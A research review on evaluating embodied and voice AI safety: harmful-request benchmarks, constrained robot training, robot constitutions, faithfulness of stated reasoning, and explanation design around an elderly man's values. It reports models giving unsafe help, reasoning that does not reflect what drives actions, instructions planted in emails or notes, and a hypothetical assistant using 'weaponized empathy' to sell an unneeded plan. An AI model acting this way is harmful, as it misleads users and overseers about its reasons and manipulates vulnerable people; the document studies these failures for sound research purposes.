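Han and colleagues also played a tenth of the requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in five synthetic voices that differed in apparent age and sex. Its unsafe rate was between 68.3% and 72.1% for every voice. The rate was 0.2 points higher for the girl's voice than for the woman's and 2.8 points lower for the boy's than for the man's, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the child would be the one harmed, the model gave unsafe help 80.6% of the time. With about 290 requests per voice, the test could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a large drop in unsafe help to children. The comparison can't show whether the model failed to recognize the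 child's voice or recognized it and helped anyway.

STOU has two limits that matter for work on personal values. First, every request in it is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Second, harm to the wearer is a different kind of problem from harm to other people. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. That is a serious failure if the user is a child or wants to injure himself. But if Ana's father understands that the stool wobbles and still wants to change his own bulb, it is his choice. A benchmark that labels each request in advance doesn't distinguish between these cases.

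### Teaching a robot to stay within a limit

Robots can do damage without a person's help. The usual training for a vision-language-action model rewards finishing the task, and nothing in that reward distinguishes a clean delivery of tea from one that knocked over a lamp on the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, added a separate count of unsafe events and a limit on it:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

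The cost goes up by 1 each time the robot breaks a safety rule, and later steps count slightly less than earlier ones. Training works with one number more easily than with two, so a standard method combines them, using a penalty weight λ (lambda) that can't be negative:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the robot to raise the score, then adjusts λ, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem. Suppose the limit is 2 and the robot can fetch a cup in two ways:

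| Route | Reward | Cost | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, brushing past the stove | 10 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |

With no penalty, the robot takes the quick route. That route's cost is above the limit, so the penalty λ rises without anyone having to set it by hand. Once λ passes two-thirds, the careful route scores higher.

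Zhang and colleagues trained a robot this way in simulated homes. Their rules covered five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles no longer in view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The table compares the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains for task success without explicit safety limits.

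| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total violations across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and the success rate rose slightly. This is a large improvement, but a robot that still averages eight violations per fetched object isn't ready to work in an 82-year-old's flat.

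A more basic weakness of limiting expected cost is that it controls only the average. A robot that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 200 in the hundredth averages 2, so it meets a limit of 2. *VLSA* (2025) similarly argues that this kind of training tends to treat safety as a penalty instead of a firm constraint, and proposes adding a layer that enforces constraints while the robot is running.

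Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, keep the safety in training but change the question the robot learns to answer. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position:

safety value = the smallest future safety margin, if the robot acts as safely as it can

Suppose a robot rolling towards the stairs is 50 centimetres from the edge but needs 80 to stop. Its current margin is +50, but its safety value is −30, because even with the best braking it will end up 30 centimetres past the edge. A count of violations would not show this danger, since it stays at zero until the robot crosses the edge. When the safety value is comfortably positive, training rewards only progress on the task. Otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety.

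The margins come from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rates each camera frame on points such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The researchers calibrated its ratings against whether anything unsafe happened in the run. "Success" in the next table means the robot finished the task with no violations.

| Simulated task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
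|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Drive a small robot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Navigate a home | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch an object in a home | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The paper reports an average fall in cost of 57%, but the falls in these five rows average about 47%. ShieldVLA is still better in every row. It also did better when the researchers changed the colours and lighting. With both changed, SafeVLA's cost for the small indoor robot rose from 14.6 to 22.7, and ShieldVLA's rose from 6.9 to 10.7.

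Even so, the better method completed only 32% to 68% of runs cleanly, all of them in simulation. Replacing the graded ratings with a plain collision signal made the arm more cautious. Its cost fell from 3.50 to 1.20, but its success rate also fell, from 45% to 25%.

The mathematics also allows costs for events other than broken lamps. A designer could add a cost of 1 each time the robot finishes something that Ana's father had started himself, and let him set the limit. Detecting this would be the hard part, because a collision is easier to recognize on camera than the fact that he hadn't finished.

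### Rules in plain language

Developers can also set limits with a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of a model's instructions. In the Google DeepMind paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically. They took ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing chores. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it. Gemini then wrote good and bad instructions a robot might receive in that scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones.

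The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can tell when an instruction is undesirable in its context. For example, grabbing a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for one clearing a dinner table. Other questions come from hospital injury reports. One question describes a 68-year-old woman who is about to stand on a kitchen chair to reach a shelf.

With the best generated constitution, a model's answers agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically amending the rules to handle difficult cases raised one constitution's agreement rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. Long, detailed constitutions also remained more effective when the underlying model was compromised, while short ones depended more on the model already being well aligned.

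Sermanet and colleagues state that desirability is subjective and can differ between individuals, and they deal with this by having people vote on the right answer. Voting is sensible for questions about chainsaws. But if seven people in ten would want a robot to fasten the buttons of a man with shaky hands, a robot that left Ana's father to do it himself would score worse. The format could still serve him well, because "Let him dress himself unless he asks for help" is a good rule. Testing it would require using his own answers as the correct ones.

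Later versions of ASIMOV come closer to testing action. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models understand injuries, obey the limits of a particular robot body and notice danger developing in a video. *ARC* also reports that every leading model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together.

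The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. Google DeepMind describes four abilities that it tests in a model that directs a robot:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits
- triggering a stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withholding tasks that the robot's movement model can't do reliably
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

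Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the new reasoning model is the company's safest for robots so far, both in following safety constraints and in tests of human proximity, but the announcement gives no scores. *ARC* objects that passing the benchmark doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The objection is fair, but it applies to any benchmark.

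### Collisions, norms and a shirt

Avoiding collisions, following widely shared norms and respecting one person's values are separate achievements, and the tests cover them unevenly. For example, a robot can avoid bumping into Ana's father but still open his post, or leave his post alone but button his shirt when he would rather do it himself.

| Test | Collisions and physical hazards | Shared norms | One person's values |
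|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas in three forms (Yang and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| STOU (Han and colleagues) | Only through advice | Yes | No |
| SafeVLA and ShieldVLA | Yes, in simulation | No | No |
| First ASIMOV (Sermanet and colleagues) | Judgments about them | Yes | No, a vote decides |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Yes | Partly | No, but it tests asking for help |

The last column is empty partly because personal values are hard to test at scale. Researchers can test one rule about stoves on a thousand simulated robots, but testing a rule about Ana's father requires his participation. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports finding no benchmark that scores whether real robots fulfil real users' intentions over several sessions.

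Some newer robot tests have features that a study of personal values could borrow. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) separates whether a goal is acceptable from whether the robot can pursue it safely. The robot's possible responses include refusing, asking a question, going ahead under stated conditions and handing over to a person. Changing a light bulb, for example, is an acceptable goal that needs conditions, such as a proper ladder and the power switched off, so refusing would be the wrong response even if it looked safe.

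*LEASH* (2026) tests five kinds of risk, some of them on a physical robot. Its tests of unexpected events use a separate label for a robot that stays safe because it never attempts the task. A study of personal values needs the same label, because otherwise a robot that does nothing will appear to respect everyone's independence.

### Does acting require better values?

A common argument is that a system has to be better aligned to be safe outside text, because a larger range of possible actions exposes more of the errors in its values. For example, a model that gives too little weight to privacy may never show this error in a chat about recipes. If the same model controls a robot with an arm and a camera in a hallway full of letters, it has many ways to invade someone's privacy.

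The number of options matters as well as their kind. A system that picks the action it rates highest tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the system's ratings contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, it overrates its choice by 0.56 with two options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. More options therefore make the same quality of judgment more dangerous, though each extra option adds less than the one before. If the system overrates every option equally, its choice doesn't change.

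Long tasks add to the problem. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) examines AI agents that can read email, edit files, look through a camera and write programs to move a robot arm. It counts a run as unsafe if any step leads to an unsafe outcome. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of leading to one, a ten-step task would be unsafe about 5% of the time and a 200-step task about 63% of the time.

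SafeVLA's results fit this argument. Its safety violation score was 1.9 for finding an object and 0.4 for picking one up, but 8.1 for a task that combined the two, several times their sum. Without the safety training, the separate scores added up to 19.4 and the combined task scored 43.4. However, the combined task may score higher because it takes longer, and its violations are mostly clumsiness, which doesn't show that the robot undervalues the objects it knocks over.

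In the study of dilemmas, the models had the same choices with images as with text, yet changing the form of the input was enough to change their decisions. Good conduct in text is therefore poor evidence of good conduct when a model responds to images, whether or not systems that act need to meet a higher standard.

The argument needs an experiment that keeps a model's values fixed and varies only what it can do, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published one. The argument also suggests limiting what a robot can do, which doesn't require changing its values. If the robot can't open the medicine cabinet, for example, the values that guide its decisions about medicine matter much less.

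### Does obedience remove the need?

One could reply that a robot that reliably follows instructions doesn't need good values of its own, because its user supplies them. A decorator can paint a room well without sharing the owner's taste. If Ana's father says "Leave the shirt to me", an obedient robot leaves it, and nobody has to infer how much he values independence. Instructions can also be standing rules, as in a constitution, and can include "Stop when I say so" and "Ask if you aren't sure".

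This reply is largely right about one person's values in everyday tasks. A direct request is better evidence about the shirt than any number of inferences from his voice or cupboards. The finding that detailed constitutions protect better against a compromised model also suggests that written rules can partly substitute for a model's own values.

The reply fails for shared norms because every request in STOU is an instruction, so a perfectly obedient assistant would have an unsafe rate of 100%. Someone other than the person asking where to hide the camera has to decide which instructions the system should refuse. Developers could write those refusals as higher-ranking instructions. The system would then have to recognise the cases they cover and refuse, but Gemini 3 Flash often recognised such cases and helped anyway.

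A system that follows instructions must also determine whose instructions to follow. An agent that reads email may find an instruction in a message from a stranger, and one with a camera may find it on a note stuck to the fridge. *LEASH* includes such planted instructions among its risks. Liu and colleagues found that systems that are better at following instructions are easier to persuade, which points to the same problem. A robot ought to change course if Ana's father disagrees with it about his own shirt, but not if he disagrees with it about his neighbour's privacy. A system trained to be agreeable may not distinguish between these cases.

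Another objection is to the word "reliable". On ASIMOV-2.0, leading models from 2025 often broke explicit limits when they had to reason about a robot's body and surroundings. Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions for its July model. If that progress continues, it will weaken this objection but not the one about harmful requests.

The hardest part is inferring what people leave unsaid. A widower who asks a robot to "tidy the kitchen" may not mention his half-finished crossword, the stale bread he keeps for the birds or his late wife's mug. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a benchmark called PRISM, in which working out unstated intentions was a significant bottleneck for every family of models. The robot can ask about the mug, but if it asks about everything, it saves him little work. It needs some estimate of his values to judge which questions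 are worth asking. That estimate can be much rougher than the one it would need to act without asking, because a mistake would briefly irritate him rather than lose him the mug.

One experiment could test both positions. Researchers would give a model the same description of a person's values and the same chores in every run, but vary whether it could choose from three, thirty or three hundred actions. In half of the runs, the model could ask questions. The person would judge each action afterwards, and the researchers would count unwanted actions, questions and unfinished chores. If unwanted actions rose with the number of options when the model couldn't ask questions, but stayed low when it could, the reply would hold for personal values. If they rose even when it could ask, the model would need a better understanding of the person or fewer available actions.

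Such a test should include at least one moment when the robot has no time to ask questions. If the ladder begins to slip while Ana's father is on it, the robot can't ask whether he minds being held, but nearly everyone would want to be caught, so it can rely on that shared norm. If he is only swaying a little, as he does every time, some people would want a hand on their back and others would be furious, and the robot still doesn't have time to ask which he prefers before he changes the bulb or falls.

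## Testing the system's explanations

Suppose the robot puts a hand on the father's back while he is changing the bulb. Once he is down, he asks why, and it answers, "You were swaying, and staying safe matters to you." This answer helps him only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually moved the arm. He also has to understand it and be able to dispute it if the system has misjudged him. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The robot's answer is clear, but the arm may have moved only because the training data contained many people on ladders.

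### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Many robot models now write out a chain of reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a system's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing more words lets a model do more computation, whatever the words are.

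The researchers studied self-driving cars, where the action is a planned path. In one test, they compared versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions reasoned differently in 200 scenes and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to an expert driver's.

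If the reasoning determined the path, better paths should have come with better reasoning. They did to some extent, since the car's sideways error fell most reliably when the later version also reasoned better. But paths also improved in scenes that both versions described wrongly, and in scenes where the earlier version had reasoned better. Foutter and colleagues call the connection inconclusive, which is fair because the 200 scenes were split into many small groups.

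The same thing could happen with a home robot. Training might teach it to leave Ana's father's buttons alone while it still gave "He is busy" as its reason. He would be happy with the behaviour until he wasn't busy, and then he would not know what to correct.

### A critic called Pinocchio

A researcher can strictly test faithfulness by changing the system's reasoning and checking whether its action changes to match. If the researcher overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, whatever the camera image shows. Foutter and colleagues consider this impractical as a training goal, so they check for consistency instead.

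Their planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then draws a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links:

- the description fits the scene
- the justification fits the description
- the manoeuvre fits the justification
- the path fits the manoeuvre
- the path fits the justification

A faithful explanation has to pass all five checks, but an unfaithful one could pass them too. For example, a planner could compute its path directly from the camera image and generate a matching explanation separately.

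Pinocchio learned from labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The researchers then rewarded a planner for accurate paths and for passing Pinocchio's checks. They trained the planner on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| What training rewarded | Explanations consistent on all five links | Average path error |
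|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitating examples | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and passing Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made explanations more consistent with a small loss of accuracy, but nearly two in five explanations still failed at least one check. Gemini also judged these results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce explanations that Gemini accepts.

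Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. To test this, they used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner responded to the hazard in both its reasoning and its path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper's abstract reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three and could easily be chance.

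In the same test, the planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21. So in about 16 of those scenes, the car reacted well without an explanation that properly accounted for its reaction. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the model planned a path from recorded images but was never tested on the results of following it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measure directly how much a robot's action depends on its reasoning. They worked with embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), in which a robot restates its task, makes a plan, picks the current subtask, chooses a movement and lists the objects it can see before it acts. Their measure, action faithfulness, takes four steps:

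1. Let the robot complete all N reasoning steps and record its action, A.
2. Return to the same moment, stop the reasoning after i steps and make the robot act at once. Call this action Aᵢ.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the numbers that make up the two actions: AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁.
4. Repeat for every i from 0 to N.

Suppose an action consists of three distances in centimetres: left, forward and down. The figures below are invented.

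| Reasoning completed before acting | Action | Distance from the full-reasoning action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 9, 2 | 1 |
| Task and plan | 1, 8, 2 | 5 |
| Everything except the list of objects | 4, 7, 2 | 3 |
| Everything | 4, 10, 2 | 0 |

A large distance means the missing steps mattered. In the second row, the robot would have moved 3 centimetres less to the left and 2 centimetres less forward without the rest of its reasoning.

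Duan and colleagues needed this measure because they had changed how the robot reasons. The original ECoT took about five seconds per step on a single graphics card. Fast ECoT takes about 2.2 seconds because it reuses the parts of the reasoning that rarely change, such as the plan. A third version takes 0.7 seconds because the robot acts without waiting for its reasoning to finish. In simulated tasks, Fast ECoT's actions depended on its reasoning about as much as the original's did for most steps. The third version's actions generally depended less on its reasoning, probably because the reasoning lagged behind the robot's movements. If a robot of this kind displayed its reasons on a screen, the reasons Ana's father read might be out of date.

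When the robot did no reasoning at all, its action was notably close to its action after a full chain. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built on OpenVLA, a model trained to act without reasoning. The result also raises a doubt about the larger distances measured with partial chains. A half-finished chain is an unfamiliar input, so some of the change may come from the interruption itself and not from the loss of useful reasons.

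The measure also shows only that the reasoning text affected the action, and the effect may not match what the text says. A study of values should therefore change only the stated value. If the reasoning contains "He wants to do this himself", the researcher replaces it with "He wants help with this" and checks whether the robot now helps. As a control, she replaces the original sentence with "He would rather manage alone", which has the same meaning and so should not change the action.

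### Does a voice model's reasoning use the sound?

A voice model's explanation is faithful only if the sound shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

The tests gave good evidence that both models' answers depended on their reasoning. The answers changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with dummy text. They hardly changed when another model reworded the reasoning, which suggests that they depended on its meaning rather than its exact wording.

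The link from sound to reasoning was much weaker. The researchers replaced recordings with silence, which a faithful model should have reported. A language model then rated how closely the new reasoning matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On a general set of clips, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 with silence and often described sounds that weren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported hearing nothing, and scored 2.35 for animal sounds but still 3.39 on the general set. These ratings are rough because some of the overlap may come from the question, which stayed the same.

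The models also gave too much weight to words. In another test, the researchers overlaid the original sound with a voice repeating a wrong answer. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals fell from about 75% to about 25%, although the animals were still audible. This fits Billa's finding that some speech models form a transcript internally and rely on it.

According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), existing audio models performed best with little or no reasoning, and their performance fell as the reasoning grew longer. Newer models may do better, but the 2026 tests of voice systems mostly measured the systems' behavior, not whether their written reasons were based on the sound.

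A similar test for values would take little work. Suppose a model is given a recording of Ana's father turning down help, and its explanation cites his tense voice as evidence of how much he values independence. Researchers could then play it the same words in a flat voice, and again in a tense voice from a different speaker. The model's explanation should cite a tense voice for the tense recording but not for the flat one. If it cites a tense voice for both, the explanation for the flat recording relies on evidence that isn't in the audio.

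### Reading concepts inside a robot's model

A model's stated reasons are part of its output, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of it. Concept-based analysis instead examines the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) for patterns that correspond to ideas people recognise.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of such patterns in *SAFE-Dict*. They had a language model write instructions that each featured one target concept, such as "bowl" or "gasoline". They then fed these to a robot model along with images and recorded the activations in its last decoder layer. For each concept, the dictionary stores the direction in which the activations varied most. When the robot receives a new instruction, the method breaks its activations down into a few of these concepts. In principle, this could reveal that "gasoline" is active when the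 stated plan mentions only a can.

Wen and colleagues report that weakening the harmful concepts cut the success rate of attacks by over 70%. This suggests that the patterns affect what the robot does rather than merely accompany it.

Values would be harder to read this way than gasoline. A pattern built from sentences about independence would show that independence was involved but not whether the robot was respecting or overriding it. The method finds a direction for each concept but doesn't determine which end means more of it, so Wen and colleagues use only the size of each activation to measure danger. That works for gasoline because any involvement is a warning sign. For independence, the researcher would also need examples that show which end is which.

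Even a concept that researchers can read easily may have little influence on the robot. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models and found 79 concepts concerning motion, objects and space. The instruction was readable from the activations of all five models. But in four of them, it influenced the robot's actions less than the picture did whenever the scene alone made the task obvious. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 99.2% of one set of object tasks with an instruction and at 96.0% with a blank one. On another set, where the robot needed the instruction to know the goal, blanking it reduced success from 98.8% to 12.0%. So if Ana's father says "Leave the cup", his words may be readable from the model's activations while the arm fetches the cup anyway, because that is what it usually does in such a scene.

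To find out what drives a robot arm, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. One model, π0.5, repeated the movement from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Overwriting the part of a model that produces movements should change the movements, so where the arm went is more revealing. After making the recording on a physical robot, the researchers moved a block 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and picked up whatever block was there, or closed on empty air.

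A robot that announces "I'm getting your cup" may therefore be moving to where cups usually are. Analyzing its activations can reveal this, but its stated reasons would not. Inserting activations creates an artificial situation, and the models may rely more on what the camera shows in ordinary use. But Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after objects were moved slightly, so the problem isn't confined to their experiment.

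### Explaining what the robot is aiming for

Ana's father can't do much with a list of activations, even a faithful one. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) compares ways of explaining a robot's reward function. One approach is to describe the considerations in it. The robot that carries his tea could list them all with their weights, name only the most important, or combine several under a heading such as "protecting your things". The other approach is to show behaviour. The robot could demonstrate its best and worst routes, show what it would do when a wrong move would have the worst consequences, or break one decision down into what each consideration contributed.

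Asking him whether he understands would measure only his confidence. Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of what he has actually grasped.

| Test | What he does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Explains in his own words how the robot decides | Overlap with the true considerations and their ranking |
| Selection | Picks the considerations from a list and weights them | The same overlap |
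| Choice | Picks the route that the robot would rate best | Share of correct choices |
| Demonstration | Shows the best route by the robot's standards | 1 minus the share of the possible reward that his route loses |

The overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Suppose the robot gives different weights to speed, spills and the laptop. Its list then has three considerations and three comparisons between them, or six items. If he mentions only speed and the laptop and ranks those two correctly, he has three of the six and scores .5. In the demonstration test, if the best route earns 10 points and his earns 8, he scores .8.

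It makes sense to use both kinds of test, because someone can know that the robot ranks the laptop above speed and still be surprised by its route. Sanneman and Shah predict that descriptions will work better in simple settings and demonstrations in complicated ones. Their paper only plans the experiment, so it reports no results. For values, researchers could add a question about a situation the explanation didn't cover, such as what the robot would do if he dropped his keys. If he has understood that the robot treats independence as important to him, he should expect it to wait.

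Robots can also show their intentions by how they move. Sanneman and Shah cite a 2013 definition by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who call a movement legible if it lets an observer confidently infer the robot's goal. If a cup stands next to a pillbox, the shortest reach to either one looks much the same until the last moment. A reach that curves early towards the cup's side takes a little longer but gives Ana's father time to object. To test legibility, researchers can stop a video partway through the reach and ask people what the robot is about to pick up.

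Legible movement shows what the robot is going to do but not why. It also doesn't help when the robot decides not to act, because a robot that lets a man button his own shirt to respect his independence looks just like one that hasn't detected that he is struggling. The robot that is holding back would have to signal its decision, perhaps by turning towards him and then folding its arm.

### Explanations that people only hear

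In the 2026 chat study, participants could read the model's reasons for all 57 questionnaire items and skip any that didn't interest them. If each reason were 60 words long, reading them all aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 23 minutes. A listener can't skim or glance back, and has to remember the evidence while deciding whether it supports the conclusion. A spoken explanation therefore has to be short, with the full version available on a screen or on paper.

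Evidence from voice or gesture is also harder to check. When Gemini cited the cheap kebab, P1 could see what Gemini was relying on and laugh at it. "You sounded hesitant" is already an interpretation. To check it, Ana's father would need to hear the recording, and even then he might not agree that he sounds hesitant. A gesture is even harder to check because he may not remember making it.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested spoken explanations of inferred values. A first study could give people the same explanation in writing, as speech, and as speech followed by the relevant clip. Some explanations would rest on evidence as irrelevant as the kebab. If people caught fewer of these flawed explanations in speech than in writing, spoken explanations would need extra protection against error. The next day, the researchers would ask participants what the system had concluded, what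 evidence it had used and what would change its conclusion.

### When an explanation changes someone's mind

People can't dispute an explanation that has already persuaded them. One participant, P6, had said that national security mattered to him, but Gemini's explanation contradicted this because he had never raised the subject. On reading it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He had started to doubt his own answer because of a lack of evidence, which Yun and colleagues regard as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment.

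The form of the explanations may have made this more likely. Gemini wrote all of them in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, and sometimes in the participant's own language. P6 was therefore reading an account of himself worded as his own thoughts.

Participants didn't always give in to Gemini's explanations. Gemini gave P19 a 5 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants, on the grounds that he enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot. He had answered 2 and stood by it, even though the explanation sounded like him. He may have found it easier to resist than P6 did because Gemini cited something he had done and he knew why he had done it, while P6 had no remark or action to reinterpret.

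A study also can't count every revised answer as harm, because some revisions are corrections. P17, for example, realised from the explanations that he had misread some of the questions. The study could include false explanations, equally fluent, for scores that the system never inferred. If people move towards the false scores as readily as towards the real ones, the explanations are persuading them rather than informing them. The researchers would have to tell participants about the false explanations afterwards, and could repeat the questionnaire a month later to see whether any changes had lasted.

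### Reasons a person can argue with

Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction, or features that make people stop and think before they accept a conclusion. They suggest giving reasons for and against the conclusion, stating uncertainty, and letting people inspect and edit the evidence. The following example shows how a system might do this when it infers that Ana's father values independence.

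| | Voice clip | Robot's observation |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | He paused for four seconds and said, "No, I can manage" | He moved the cups to the low shelf on three mornings |
| Reason for the inference | He turned down help | He can now reach the cups without asking |
| Reason against it | He was on the stairs and may have been out of breath | His shoulder may hurt |
| Stated uncertainty | "I've heard this once, and you often pause that long" | "I've seen this in one room, with one kind of object" |
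| What he can check | The clip, next to one of him answering an ordinary question | A short video that shows both shelves |
| What he can change | Correct the words, add "out of breath" or delete the clip | Add "sore shoulder" or delete the observation |

The comparison clip shows his usual pace, and the video shows the shelf he could have used instead. People should also be able to add evidence. P14 had given caring for nature a 6, but Gemini gave it a 2. He was surprised that Gemini hadn't connected nature with what he said about meditation. If he had been able to edit the evidence, he could have made the connection himself.

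A system's stated uncertainty has to be calibrated. Displaying Gemini's 95% confidence could only have made its mistake about P10 and shame more convincing. Researchers should also check spoken phrases, by counting how many of the conclusions a system calls "fairly likely" agree with the baseline.

Edits should also change the system's conclusion. Suppose it starts with even odds that independence is a high priority for him. It counts the voice clip as 1.5 to 1 in favour and the cups as 2 to 1, which gives combined odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of .75. If he explains that his shoulder hurts and deletes the cups, the odds should fall to 1.5 to 1, or .60. If the probability stays at .75, either the system ignored his edit or the cups never affected its conclusion. An edit button can therefore also test whether the explanation is faithful, as long as the system recalculates its conclusion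 from the remaining evidence and doesn't just remove a line from the screen.

### What friction costs

Yun and colleagues propose these features but didn't test them. They draw on *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. The experiment used decisions that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. We don't yet know whether forcing works as well when the question is what matters to someone, or when the machine is talking to them.

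The dislike matters because people can switch off a feature or buy a product without it. Friction also takes time. In the scout game, the fullest explanations made play longer without helping the scouts learn significantly more. If a home system asked Ana's father to review 20 inferences a day at 30 seconds each, he would spend ten minutes a day on it. He would probably soon approve them without listening, which is worse than not asking him because the system would treat its guesses as confirmed.

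Yun and colleagues accept that friction may not suit every product, and that tools for work may need to be quick. For a home system, it makes more sense to vary the friction according to how much depends on the inference. The robot can put the cups on the low shelf without discussing it, since he can move them back. If it is about to stop offering him help on the stairs because it thinks he values independence, it should first ask how he feels about being helped there, and then tell him what it has concluded.

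## Protecting users and bystanders

The more accurately a system infers what matters to Ana's father, the more easily someone can use that knowledge against him. Suppose it correctly infers that he values independence, and the company behind it wants to sell him a premium care plan for £30 a month. It tells him warmly, "You've always managed your own life. With the premium plan, you'd never have to ask Ana for anything." He feels understood and buys the plan, even though the council already provides everything in it for free.

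Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for the use of apparent understanding to steer people or extract information from them. The idea came from interviews in which participants imagined the worst such a system could do, so it is a warning about what could happen, not evidence that it has. Day was not selling anything, and the study did not measure whether knowing people's values makes them easier to steer.

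### Matching values and serving welfare

The sales pitch appealed to the father's values but harmed his welfare. A robot that hid the stepladder might fail in the opposite way, saving him from a broken hip while ignoring what he cares about. Respecting a person's values usually also serves their welfare, because living by one's values is a large part of doing well. Values and welfare are easiest to tell apart when someone else stands to gain from the advice.

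Yun and colleagues argue that people are badly equipped to notice when this happens. When another person tries to influence us, we can guess at motives such as money or status, and we sometimes sense that something is off. But a chatbot's objectives come from its training and instructions, which its users can't inspect. They add that a chatbot has no reputation to lose. This is less convincing, because the company behind it does have a reputation to lose, and people fall for human salesmen too. Still, Ana's father knows that a man on his doorstep with a brochure is selling something, and he has no such clue when the pitch comes from the assistant that reminded him about his tablets that morning.

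Speech seems to restore some of the cues about intent that text lacks, but it may make intent even harder to judge. A warm tone is weak evidence of goodwill in a person, but not in synthetic speech, where the tone is a configurable setting.

One remedy in the paper is to separate supportive content from suggestions and reveal the intent behind them. On a screen, a suggestion could go in a labelled box. A spoken assistant could finish its sympathetic reply, pause, and then say, "I also have a suggestion, and the company earns money if you take it." The paper also recommends letting users read the system's reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning is faithful.

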